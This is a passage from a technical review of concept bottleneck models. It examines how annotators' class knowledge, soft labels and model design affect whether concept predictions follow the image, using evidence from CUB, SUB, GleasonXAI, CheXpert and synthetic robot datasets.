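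Saralajew and colleagues then asked where models get their species accuracy, since many exceed 70%. They trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, to predict the species from the concept values of finished models:

| Model | Training labels | Model's own species accuracy | Probe on concept values | Probe on rounded values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | Class-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
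| CEM | Class-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| CBM | Image-level | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| CEM | Image-level | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

The CEMs use information that isn't in their concept values. The probe reached 75.0% accuracy with class-level training labels and 68.6% with image-level ones when given a CEM's internal concept vectors instead of these values, close to the model's own accuracy.

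The CBM trained on image-level labels is more relevant here. Its concept values were enough to identify 57.2% of the birds, compared with only 37.5% for the workers' labels. The audit uses 37.5% as the centre of a "reference band" rather than as a ceiling, because a model can detect features more reliably than one crowdworker. However, this CBM was trained jointly, so the species labels could also have shaped its concept values directly. A model trained on image-level labels can evidently still have a lot of class information in its concepts, wherever that information comes from.

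#### Restricting what each concept can see

To trace the source, Saralajew and colleagues built a model in which they could limit the part of the photograph available to each concept. It used BagNet, an image network that examines small patches separately, and took the highest score from any patch as the concept value. They trained only on class-level concept labels and then fitted a probe to the concept values:

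| What each score can use | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from concept values |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image (ResNet50) | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| A patch of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| A patch of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| A patch of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Saralajew and colleagues, who used images of 224 by 224 pixels, conclude that most of the class information in ResNet50's concept values comes from outside a small local patch. Some of that information may be legitimate, though, because a small patch can't show the shape of a whole wing or a pattern across several body parts. They also acknowledge that changing the network may change more than the size of the patch. The fall from 72.1% to 42.8% therefore doesn't measure how much of the larger network's class information is illegitimate.

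They also tried adding a species loss to the 33-pixel model, which raised species accuracy from 42.8% to 55.0% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. This is good evidence that joint training can pull concept values away from their labels. Making all the concepts share one representation lowered both accuracies. In a separate test on an ordinary CBM, they made the model use only the direction of its internal features and concept weights, not their overall size. Species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%, so size had been important for telling species apart.

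#### Looking at the head to predict the belly

The small patches also let Saralajew and colleagues see where a concept score came from. They trained the 33-pixel model once on each kind of label and checked whether the highest-scoring patch was within about 34 pixels of the body part named in the concept. They counted only visible parts and concepts that the model had correctly marked as present.

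| Body part that the concept names | Class-level labels | Image-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or beak | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With class-level labels, the model often used the head to predict features of the body, wings and tail. This works because the head is a good clue to the species, and the species determines every label. With image-level labels, the model used the part that the label describes much more often.

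This is the best available evidence about what CUB's workers recorded. If they had recognised the species from the head and inferred what the belly looked like, training a model on their answers would have favoured using the head too. The change suggests that their answers depended substantially on the part they were asked about.

The comparison is confounded, however, because Saralajew and colleagues weighted the image-level labels by their certainty marks (0.1 for "not visible", 0.4 for "guessing", 0.75 for "probably" and 1 for "definitely") but gave every class-level label a weight of 1. The better localisation could come partly from giving hidden features little weight. Training with equal weights on the image-level labels would separate the effect of the weighting from that of the labels themselves.

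The improvement was also limited in a stricter test, which used pairs of concepts with the same description but different body parts, such as a white belly and a white throat, and checked whether the patch was closer to the correct part. The model passed 56.9% of the time with image-level labels and 51.9% with class-level labels, where chance is 50%.

#### Blurring the evidence

Saralajew and colleagues also blurred the body part named by each concept and measured how far the concept value fell. They did this only for models trained on class-level labels, so the test doesn't compare the two kinds of label.

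Blurring the part lowered the CEM's concept probabilities by an average of only 0.034, which was 0.017 more than blurring a random area did. Yet it changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, and a person reading the concept values would have had little idea why.

In the 33-pixel model, whose scores run from −1 to 1, blurring a part lowered the scores of its concepts by 0.437 on average, 0.355 more than blurring a random area did. Most of this drop came from the head, where blurring lowered concept scores by 0.755, compared with 0.135 for other parts.

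The audit also found that CBMs and CEMs trained on image-level labels matched 84% of the class-level labels, but only 80% of the image-level labels for new photographs. The workers' image-level labels matched only 82% of the class-level labels. The models may have learned to ignore individual workers' mistakes, or joint training with species labels may have made their concept predictions closer to what is typical of each species.

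### CUB-S and the reference for its annotators

Collins and colleagues don't mention showing the CUB-S participants the species name with each photograph, or choosing people who knew about birds. The participants may have formed an overall impression of a bird while labelling it, but there is little reason to think that most of them recognised the species. The sceptics' premise seems weak for the labels themselves, as it did with CUB's workers.

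The case for class knowledge is much stronger in the way Collins and colleagues scored the participants. To calculate each person's calibration error, they took the "correct" concepts from CUB's original annotations, averaged over all birds of the same species. They call these averages a suitable approximation that is much less noisy than CUB-S, but emphasise that they are not definitive ground truth.

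This reference penalises people who correctly describe an unusual bird. Suppose 80% of a species' photographs show black underparts and 20% show white ones. A participant who sees a white one and answers "white, 100%" gets a large error, while someone who ignores the photograph and gives the species' usual colours gets a much smaller one. The problem may be worse in CUB-S than in CUB as a whole, because the team deliberately included many photographs that models had misclassified, and some of those birds may look unusual.

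The reference can also make accurate people look overconfident. Take two equally common species, one with white bellies in 80% of photographs and the other in 20%. A perfect observer answers 100% for every white belly and 0% for every other. Of the white-bellied birds, 80% belong to the first species and 20% to the second, so the average reference value for them is

$$0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68.$$

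For the other birds it is 0.32. The observer is never wrong, yet appears to overestimate large probabilities and underestimate small ones, with a calibration error of 0.32. Rounding the species averages to 0 or 1 reduces the error to 0.20 but doesn't remove the pattern.

Collins and colleagues found this pattern in CUB-S, and the participants' habit of rounding probably accounts for some of it. They also acknowledge that some of the apparent error comes from details missing from CUB's labels, although checking the answers by hand revealed real mistakes too. Without a reference for each photograph, we can't tell how much of the error is due to the participants.

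The choice of reference matters for training too. If researchers use species averages to correct people's predictable errors, the correction will pull each answer towards what is typical of the species. That would add class knowledge to labels that originally contained little of it.

### GleasonXAI's annotators started from the grade

The pathologists who labelled concepts for GleasonXAI had far more class knowledge, because Mittmann and colleagues gave it to them. One to six other pathologists had already graded each image, and when there were several, the team merged their outlines with an algorithm. The team then sent the images to groups of three new pathologists, with the area of one Gleason pattern outlined at a time, and asked them to mark the tissue features that explained that pattern.

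The new pathologists could depart from the given grade or write their own description, but Mittmann and colleagues report that the labels largely aligned with the grade. Most departures were between neighbouring patterns (3 and 4, or 4 and 5), where pathologists often disagree anyway.

In the model above, the grade gives all three pathologists a similar class belief. Suppose some tissue is so ambiguous that, without a grade, half of pathologists would choose "individual glands" (pattern 3) and half "poorly formed glands" (pattern 4). Three independent pathologists would then all agree 25% of the time. If 90% would choose "poorly formed glands" after being told that the area is pattern 4, all three would agree 73% of the time ($0.9^3+0.1^3=0.73$). The average soft label for that concept would rise from 0.5 to 0.9, although the tissue looks the same.

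Mittmann and colleagues measured agreement using Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They counted whether each pathologist used a label anywhere in an image:

| Gleason pattern | Kappa for the pattern | Kappa for its concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.78 | Individual glands 0.71, compressed glands 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.68 | Poorly formed glands 0.53, cribriform glands 0.43, glomeruloid glands 0.33 |
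| 5 | 0.79 | Groups of tumour cells 0.55, cords 0.53, comedonecrosis 0.35, single cells 0.18 |

Agreement was higher for every pattern than for any of its concepts. This could be because the grade settled which pattern the pathologists chose and left them to disagree about the details. But broader categories usually produce more agreement anyway, because two people who choose different pattern 4 concepts still agree on pattern 4. Mittmann and colleagues also say that agreement on the patterns was similar to that in earlier studies, which is some evidence against a large effect of seeing the grade. Measuring that effect would require a comparison group that didn't see the grade.

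Knowing that an area is pattern 4 doesn't help anyone choose between poorly formed and cribriform glands, so soft labels that divide probability between those two probably reflect real differences in how pathologists see the tissue. Soft labels probably understate disagreement between concepts from different patterns, because knowing the grade pushes pathologists toward concepts that match it. When a pathologist chose a concept that didn't match the grade, the visual evidence was probably fairly strong.

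Class and concept are also harder to separate in GleasonXAI than in CUB. A bird can have a white belly whatever its species, but poorly formed glands count as pattern 4 by definition. A pathologist who accepts the grade therefore rules out the concepts of the other patterns. The sceptics' premise is substantially true of GleasonXAI's labels, although the grade came from people who had looked at the same tissue.

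### AwA2 and CheXpert

In AwA2, the concept labels contain only class knowledge, because every photograph of a deer has the same labels. This assumes that a class has a single fixed set of attributes, an assumption Branson and colleagues trace to work by Lampert and colleagues in 2009. It is useful for recognising animals absent from a model's training data, because someone can describe a new class by listing its attributes without labelling any photographs.

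Such a list doesn't describe what a particular photograph shows, so the visual term in the log-odds model is missing for every image. Softening the labels, for example by recording that 90% of deer have a certain feature, would make them more accurate about deer but no more informative about any particular photograph.

CheXpert is less clear-cut. Its labelling program derives the "No Finding" class from the concept labels, so no annotator started from the class.

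A radiologist's overall judgement could still influence the concept labels through what the report leaves out. Someone who thinks an X-ray is normal may write a short report that never mentions fractures. Collins and colleagues set observations with no label to 0, the same value as an explicit "no fracture". Some of the zeros may therefore reflect a general impression that the patient is healthy rather than a separate check for each condition.

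Radiologists also often know why a patient needed the X-ray. If the referral mentions a fever and a cough, an unclear shadow may look more like pneumonia. Like knowledge about the "No Finding" class, this knowledge about the patient adds information to the label that a model can't see in the image. CheXpert's labels don't show how large either effect is.

### How to measure class knowledge

The log-odds model suggests an experiment in which two randomly chosen groups of annotators label the same photographs, but only one group is told the species. The difference between the groups' log-odds estimates how much the name added. If the average probability for a hidden belly is 50% without the name and 90% with it, the name added $\log(0.9/0.1)=2.2$. For a clearly visible belly, the name should add much less in practice, because people who can see the answer have little reason to rely on it.

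The annotators would need to know the species or have a field guide, since a name like "Pied-billed Grebe" means little to most people. Including altered birds, such as SUB's Blue Jay with a yellow crown, would also help. If annotators who know the name still report a yellow crown, they are mainly using class knowledge to fill in what they can't see, but if they report a blue crown, they are using it even when it contradicts what they can see.

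## Do soft labels make concept predictions follow the image?

A model can be perfectly calibrated on ordinary photographs even if it infers every concept from the species. Testing whether soft labels improve grounding therefore requires images of birds whose features conflict with their species, such as a Blue Jay with a yellow crown. Bader and colleagues used SUB, which consists of such images, to test CBMs trained on both hard and soft labels. Their results are probably the most direct evidence on this question.

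### Making a Blue Jay with a yellow crown

The images in SUB come from FLUX, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step. When prompted for a Blue Jay with a yellow crown, FLUX tends to produce an ordinary Blue Jay, so the team developed Tied Diffusion Guidance. This method generates two pictures from the same noise, one of a Blue Jay with a yellow crown and one of any bird with a yellow crown. At each step, it averages the two noise predictions wherever they are similar and keeps them separate elsewhere. It gradually loosens this link and discards the second picture at the end.

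Bader and colleagues then filtered the results heavily:

1. *Species.* They generated 20 ordinary pictures of each CUB species and kept the 33 species that a bird classifier recognised every time.
2. *Attributes.* They kept 45 attributes that InternVL, a model that answers questions about images, could identify in CUB with at least 90% accuracy.
3. *Images.* For each of 1,485 combinations of species and attribute, they generated 500 images and kept the 50 in which InternVL was most confident of the new attribute. They dropped a combination if fewer than 50 images passed, which left 831.
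4. *Human checks.* Volunteers looked at 40 images per attribute, and the team removed attributes and combinations that often failed.

This left 768 combinations with 50 images each, or 38,400 images. The paper's abstract gives the number of concepts before the human checks, 45. The final number is 32, according to a summary by EML Munich, the team's research group.

### Two scores that need each other

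Bader and colleagues tested CBMs only on the 17 new attributes that are among the usual 112 concepts. *Detection* is the share of images in which the model predicts the new attribute, such as the yellow crown. *Removal* is the share in which it no longer predicts the old one, such as the blue crown.

Neither score means much alone, as four simple strategies show:

| Strategy | Detection | Removal | Average |
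|---|---|---|---|
| Look at the crown | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Always answer "no" | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Always answer "yes" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Recognise the species and recite its list | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A model that ignores the image and answers "yes" with probability $q$ gets a detection score of $q$ and a removal score of $1-q$, so its average is always 50%. Bader and colleagues point out that every CBM's detection score is below 50%, but the average of the two scores is more informative because a model could raise its detection score by answering "yes" more often.

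### More "no" answers

The table shows the results for all the concept models and people. The averages are simple means of the two scores and are not in the paper. The last column shows concept accuracy on ordinary CUB photographs.

| Model | Concept labels | Detection | Removal | Average | CUB accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, independent | Class-level, hard | 40.8% | 51.6% | 46.2% | 96.7% |
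| CBM, independent | Class-level, soft | 12.9% | 94.0% | 53.5% | 85.5% |
| CBM, joint | Class-level, hard | 34.3% | 54.0% | 44.2% | 96.9% |
| CBM, joint | Class-level, soft | 5.8% | 94.0% | 49.9% | 86.1% |
| CBM, independent | Image-level, hard | 32.8% | 73.6% | 53.2% | 85.3% |
| CBM, independent | Image-level, soft | 11.2% | 91.6% | 51.4% | 82.6% |
| CBM, joint | Image-level, hard | 27.1% | 67.1% | 47.1% | 86.0% |
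| CBM, joint | Image-level, soft | 6.1% | 92.4% | 49.2% | 75.8% |
| CBM, one network per concept | Class-level, hard | 0.4% | 100.0% | 50.2% | 79.4% |
| CEM | Class-level, hard | 45.7% | 87.2% | 66.5% | 81.3% |
| People | | 94.0% | 96.8% | 95.4% | 82.5% |

In all four comparisons, soft labels greatly improved removal and greatly reduced detection. These changes would both happen if the models simply predicted "no" more often. The averages fit this explanation, since every CBM averaged between 44% and 54% with either hard or soft labels. In an extreme case, the CBM with one network per concept got a perfect removal score because it almost never predicted either attribute, so that score doesn't show whether its predictions depended on the bird in the image.

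Accuracy on ordinary photographs also fell in every comparison, by 11 points for the two CBMs with class-level labels. We would expect this if the soft-trained models were failing to detect features that were present.

One result suggests a real improvement. With hard class-level labels, the independently trained CBM predicted the old attribute more often than the new one (48.4% of images against 40.8%), as it would if it partly reproduced the species' attribute list. With soft labels, it predicted the new attribute more often (12.9% against 6.0%). A general shift towards "no" wouldn't normally reverse the order. However, the old and new attributes are different concepts, and the shift may have affected some concepts more than others. With image-level labels, the gap in favour of the new attribute shrank from 6.4 points with hard labels to 2.8 with soft ones. Bader and colleagues don't report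 how much the scores vary between training runs.

The paper's text attributes the scores of 11.2% and 91.6% to class-level soft labels, but its table attributes them to image-level soft labels, as above. The error hardly matters because the other independently trained soft model had similar scores.

The CEM used hard labels and did much better than any CBM, so the model's design seems to have mattered more than whether its labels were soft. But this CEM may not have been typical, since its concept accuracy on CUB was only 81.3%, whereas Vandenhirtz and colleagues measured 95.1% for theirs.

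### What a fixed cutoff can hide

Bader and colleagues describe their soft labels only as annotator confidence. They don't say what number they gave to "probably", how they treated hidden parts, or what cutoff they used to turn a predicted probability into a "yes". These choices could explain much of the fall in detection.

Suppose that for a certain kind of image, a share $\eta$ of workers mark the wings as grey. Their average soft label is $a$, and the average for the other workers is $b$. The best prediction is then

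$$p=\eta a+(1-\eta)b.$$

If confidence is symmetric, with $a=0.8$ and $b=0.2$, the prediction is $0.2+0.6\eta$. This exceeds 0.5 exactly when $\eta$ does, so with a cutoff of 0.5, softening the labels changes none of the yes/no answers. If $a=0.7$ and $b=0.1$, the prediction exceeds 0.5 only when $\eta$ is above two thirds. For an image where 60% of workers see grey wings, a model trained on hard labels predicts 0.60, which counts as "yes", while one trained on these soft labels predicts 0.46, which counts as "no", even though both have learned the same thing about the image.

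This asymmetry is plausible in CUB, where a worker may doubt a "yes" but be certain of most "no" answers. Labeling hidden parts 0 would also lower predictions.

The weighting of the loss could have a similar effect. Giving positive labels extra weight, as Koh and colleagues do, raises a model's outputs, so it predicts "yes" on fairly weak evidence and much more often than it would without the weight. The paper doesn't report whether the hard-label and soft-label models used the same weight.

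A fairer test could compare a model's raw outputs for "yellow crown" on the altered Blue Jays and on ordinary ones, without applying a cutoff. If a soft-trained model outputs 0.30 for the altered birds and 0.05 for the ordinary ones, it responds to the crown, even though a cutoff of 0.5 turns both into "no". The published scores show no clear sign that soft labels improved grounding, but they can't rule out an improvement below the cutoff.

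### How far SUB's results extend

SUB tests soft labels on images where they should matter least. Because it keeps only the images in which InternVL was most confident, the new features are unusually easy to see. A model that bases its predictions on the image should detect them whatever labels it was trained on, so the low detection scores are a bad sign. But SUB doesn't include half-hidden wings or colours between red and rufous, for which annotators' uncertainty would be most useful.

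The labels also record how confident annotators said they were, not how much they disagreed with each other, and are less detailed than those in *CUB-S*. Bader and colleagues didn't test ProbCBM or stochastic CBMs, so SUB's results don't cover models that predict a distribution for each concept.

Another concern is that the CBMs learned from photographs but were tested on generated pictures. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) shows that a change of style can lower accuracy. A concept predictor was trained on abstract patterns, then tested on pictures of simple objects that showed the same concepts and varied in shape, colour and texture. It was 98% accurate on the patterns but only 77% accurate on the objects.

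The style of the generated images probably doesn't explain all of the SUB results, since Bader and colleagues chose species that a classifier trained on CUB could recognise in generated pictures. But that classifier was a different network from their CBMs, and they don't report how well the CBMs predict the concepts of unaltered generated birds. Comparing results on altered and unaltered birds would separate the effect of the new crown from the effect of the generator.

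Schmalwasser and colleagues also estimate the risk without concept labels by training a classifier to tell the two sets of images apart. On their data, the better the classifier separated the sets, the worse concept predictions transferred, with a correlation above 0.9. Researchers could apply the same check to CUB and SUB.

Changing one attribute sometimes made the bird's original species hard to recognise. For 27 of the 33 species, volunteers recognised the original species in more than half of the images they checked, but for the other six they usually didn't. A model that identifies the species and outputs its usual attributes might classify such a bird as another species and output the wrong list. This could explain why the hard-label CBMs averaged about 45%, when a model that worked this way and always identified the original species would score 0%. A detection score of 40.8% may therefore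 include birds whose new attribute happened to be on the other species' list.

Bader and colleagues also tested several general models that match images with text, including CLIP. For each attribute group, such as crown colour, the models chose one option or "none". They chose the new attribute in 39% to 47% of images, compared with 9% by chance, and the old one in 18% to 27%. Since the team didn't train them on CUB's species lists, these models must have learned the link between kinds of birds and their usual features elsewhere. Better concept labels may not be enough to remove this link from a pretrained network.

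### Correlated concepts and locality

A concept predictor can also infer one feature from another without recognising the species. If black wings and black crowns always occur together in the training data, a model can predict both from the crown. Bader and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher, which found that CBMs have trouble with highly correlated concepts.

Soft labels weaken this shortcut only if people's uncertainty depends on what is visible in the image. Suppose half of all birds have black wings and a black crown, and the rest have neither. The correlation between the two hard labels is 1. If we replace every label of 1 with 0.8 and every label of 0 with 0.2, the correlation is still 1, so the crown predicts the wing labels just as well.

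Now suppose each part is hidden in half of the photographs, independently of the other, and annotators answer 0.5 when they can't see it. Each label then has a variance of $0.5\times0.25=0.125$. The two labels vary together only when both parts are visible, which happens in a quarter of the photographs, so their covariance is $0.25\times0.25=0.0625$ and their correlation falls to 0.5. A model that predicts the wings from the crown alone now makes an error that raises its loss whenever the crown is visible and the wings are hidden. This argument supports image-level soft labels only if annotators don't guess the wings from the crown.

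One suggested remedy for correlated concepts is to train a separate network for each concept. We can't tell from SUB whether this helps, because the CBM trained this way almost always predicted "no".

Another study, by Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), examines whether CBMs respect locality, meaning that a concept prediction depends on the relevant part of the image. SUB changes the crown and checks whether the crown prediction changes too. A locality test can instead change the tail and check that the crown prediction stays the same. Grounding requires passing both tests. A model that always predicts "no" passes the locality test perfectly, while a model that identifies the species and outputs its usual concepts may fail if the new tail makes the bird look like another species. Bader and colleagues mention no soft-label results from either study.

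### Random mistakes and systematic ones

Soft labels could also fail to improve grounding because the uncertainty they record follows the wrong pattern. Schmalwasser and colleagues studied a related problem in post-hoc CBMs, which keep a trained image network fixed and learn only to map its internal features to concepts. The concept labels for these models often come from another model, such as CLIP, and can be wrong.

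Let $c^*(x)$ be the correct label for image $x$, $\tilde c(x)$ the label used in training, and $f(x)$ the network's features. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that training on the wrong labels leads to the right concept predictor if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde c(x)-c^*(x))\,f(x)\big]=0.$$

Labelling errors do harm only if they are related to something the network detects. For example, if a labeller reports a boat whenever there is water, the network can learn to detect water and call it "boat".

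The team tested this on the pictures of simple objects. The last column below shows how often the correct class rule gave the right answer when applied to the predicted concepts:

| Source of concept labels | Concept accuracy | Accuracy of trained classifier | Accuracy of correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, 25% flipped at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
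| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained classifier was nearly perfect in every case, even when the concepts were badly wrong. Randomly flipping a quarter of the labels did little harm.

Random flips don't cancel out completely. If a quarter of the labels for "red" are flipped at random, the average label is 0.75 for red objects and 0.25 for others. A model calibrated to these labels will give an obviously red object only a 75% probability of being red. Its yes-or-no answers will still be correct, because the averages stay on the right side of 0.5. Random errors therefore harm the probabilities more than the grounding, and soft labels that corrected only these errors would mainly improve calibration.

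When a bird's crown is hidden and annotators guess its label from the species, the error is systematic, because the guess correlates with features the network can detect, such as the wing pattern. Adding more annotators who make the same guess won't help, but a label of 50% that expresses their uncertainty would, because it no longer depends on the wings.

The main experiments used no human soft labels. CLIP's labels were similarity scores, so they were soft in form, while Grounding DINO's were binary. Concepts learned from CLIP's scores were less accurate, but this isn't a fair comparison of soft and hard labels because the two models made different mistakes.

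### Five models and one pair of legs

Disagreement between separately trained models can also reveal unreliable concepts. In addition to swapping the halves of CBMs, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez compared the concept predictions of five models. All five learned from hard labels for the usual 112 CUB concepts. For a photograph of a Groove-billed Ani, a mostly black bird, they gave these probabilities:

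| Concept | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black wings | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grey legs | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| All-purpose beak | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.93 |

They measured epistemic uncertainty as the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the five predictions. For grey legs, this is about $0.69-0.22=0.47$. Each model except the second is nearly certain, so most of the uncertainty comes from differences between the models' predictions. Replacing the five leg predictions with their average considerably reduced the uncertainty about the species, but the bird was wrongly predicted to be a Shiny Cowbird, another dark species.

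The numbers for the legs and the beak rise and fall together, which Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez don't discuss. This would make sense if each model predicts one of two similar species and then outputs the traits listed for that species. There would be little reason for it if the models assessed the legs and the beak separately. This is only one photograph, chosen because the models disagreed about it, so the explanation needs testing on many more.

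Across all the test photographs, the models' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on images with and without a concept) was 0.91 for the average concept, and none of the 112 concepts counted as unreliable. But these were ordinary photographs, for which predicting the concepts listed for each species works well. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez tried neither soft labels nor altered images. Running the same five models on SUB would show whether their predictions at least differ for a Blue Jay with a yellow crown, or whether all five confidently predict a blue one.

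### ProbCBM and the robots' knees

Much of the evidence comes from CUB, which is part of the difficulty. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) surveyed 123 papers on concept models and found that 72 used CUB. They also built synthetic datasets with known concepts and tested four models on them, including ProbCBM. They used no human soft labels, but their results are relevant to the claim that predicting a distribution makes a model use concepts better.

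In one task, the models sort drawings of robots into two types, Glorps and Drents, based on features such as head and foot shape. The drawings show 7,680 different robots, so a robot's type reveals much less about each of its features than a bird's species does in CUB.

Skirzyński and colleagues replaced some of each model's concept predictions with the model's own answers, rounded to yes or no. This changes nothing about which concepts the model considers present. They then did the same with the true answers and measured the change in accuracy on the robots they had intervened on:

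| Model | Its own rounded answers | True answers |
|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.0 points | +25.4 points |
| CEM | −16.4 points | +18.0 points |
| ProbCBM | −15.3 points | +3.2 points |
| Energy-based CBM | −11.2 points | −1.6 points |

ProbCBM became much less accurate when its own concept predictions were rounded to 0 or 1, so its label predictor must have relied on information that rounding removed. Some of that information may be legitimate, because a prediction of 0.6 expresses real uncertainty that is lost when it is rounded to 1. But ProbCBM also scored higher than the other three models on two measures of leakage when the concept list lacked some of the foot shapes, although this test used a single training run.

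True answers also helped ProbCBM much less than they helped the CBM, because ProbCBM can make little use of a correction to a concept it hasn't learned to detect. It replaces a corrected concept with an anchor for "present" or "absent", which it learned while training to detect that concept. The robots' knees are too hard to see in the small images, and the models detect them no better than chance, so ProbCBM's two anchors for knees are almost identical. The label predictor then receives nearly the same numbers whether a person enters "has knees" or "no knees".

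In a second version of the task, the type depended only on the mouth, feet and knees, and 87.5% of the robots were Glorps. ProbCBM classified every robot as a Glorp. Replacing all its concept predictions with people's true answers raised its accuracy to only 91.6%, compared with 97.3% for the CBM. A person's answer is most valuable for features that the model can't detect, but ProbCBM made the least use of answers about those features. The robots are far simpler than photographs of birds and the networks were small, so the size of the effect may differ in other settings, but the same could happen with any concept that ProbCBM fails to detect.

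The knees also show why confidence about individual concepts is worth recording. Skirzyński and colleagues compared corrections from a simulated expert and a language model, both right about 80% of the time. With the CBM, the expert's answers gave 42% of the improvement that perfect answers would have given, and the language model's gave only 11%. The expert was equally reliable on every concept, while the language model was guessing about the knees, which needed correcting most often. An overall reliability score would be about the same for both sources. A soft label for each concept could distinguish them, but only if the language model gave answers close to 50% when it was guessing.
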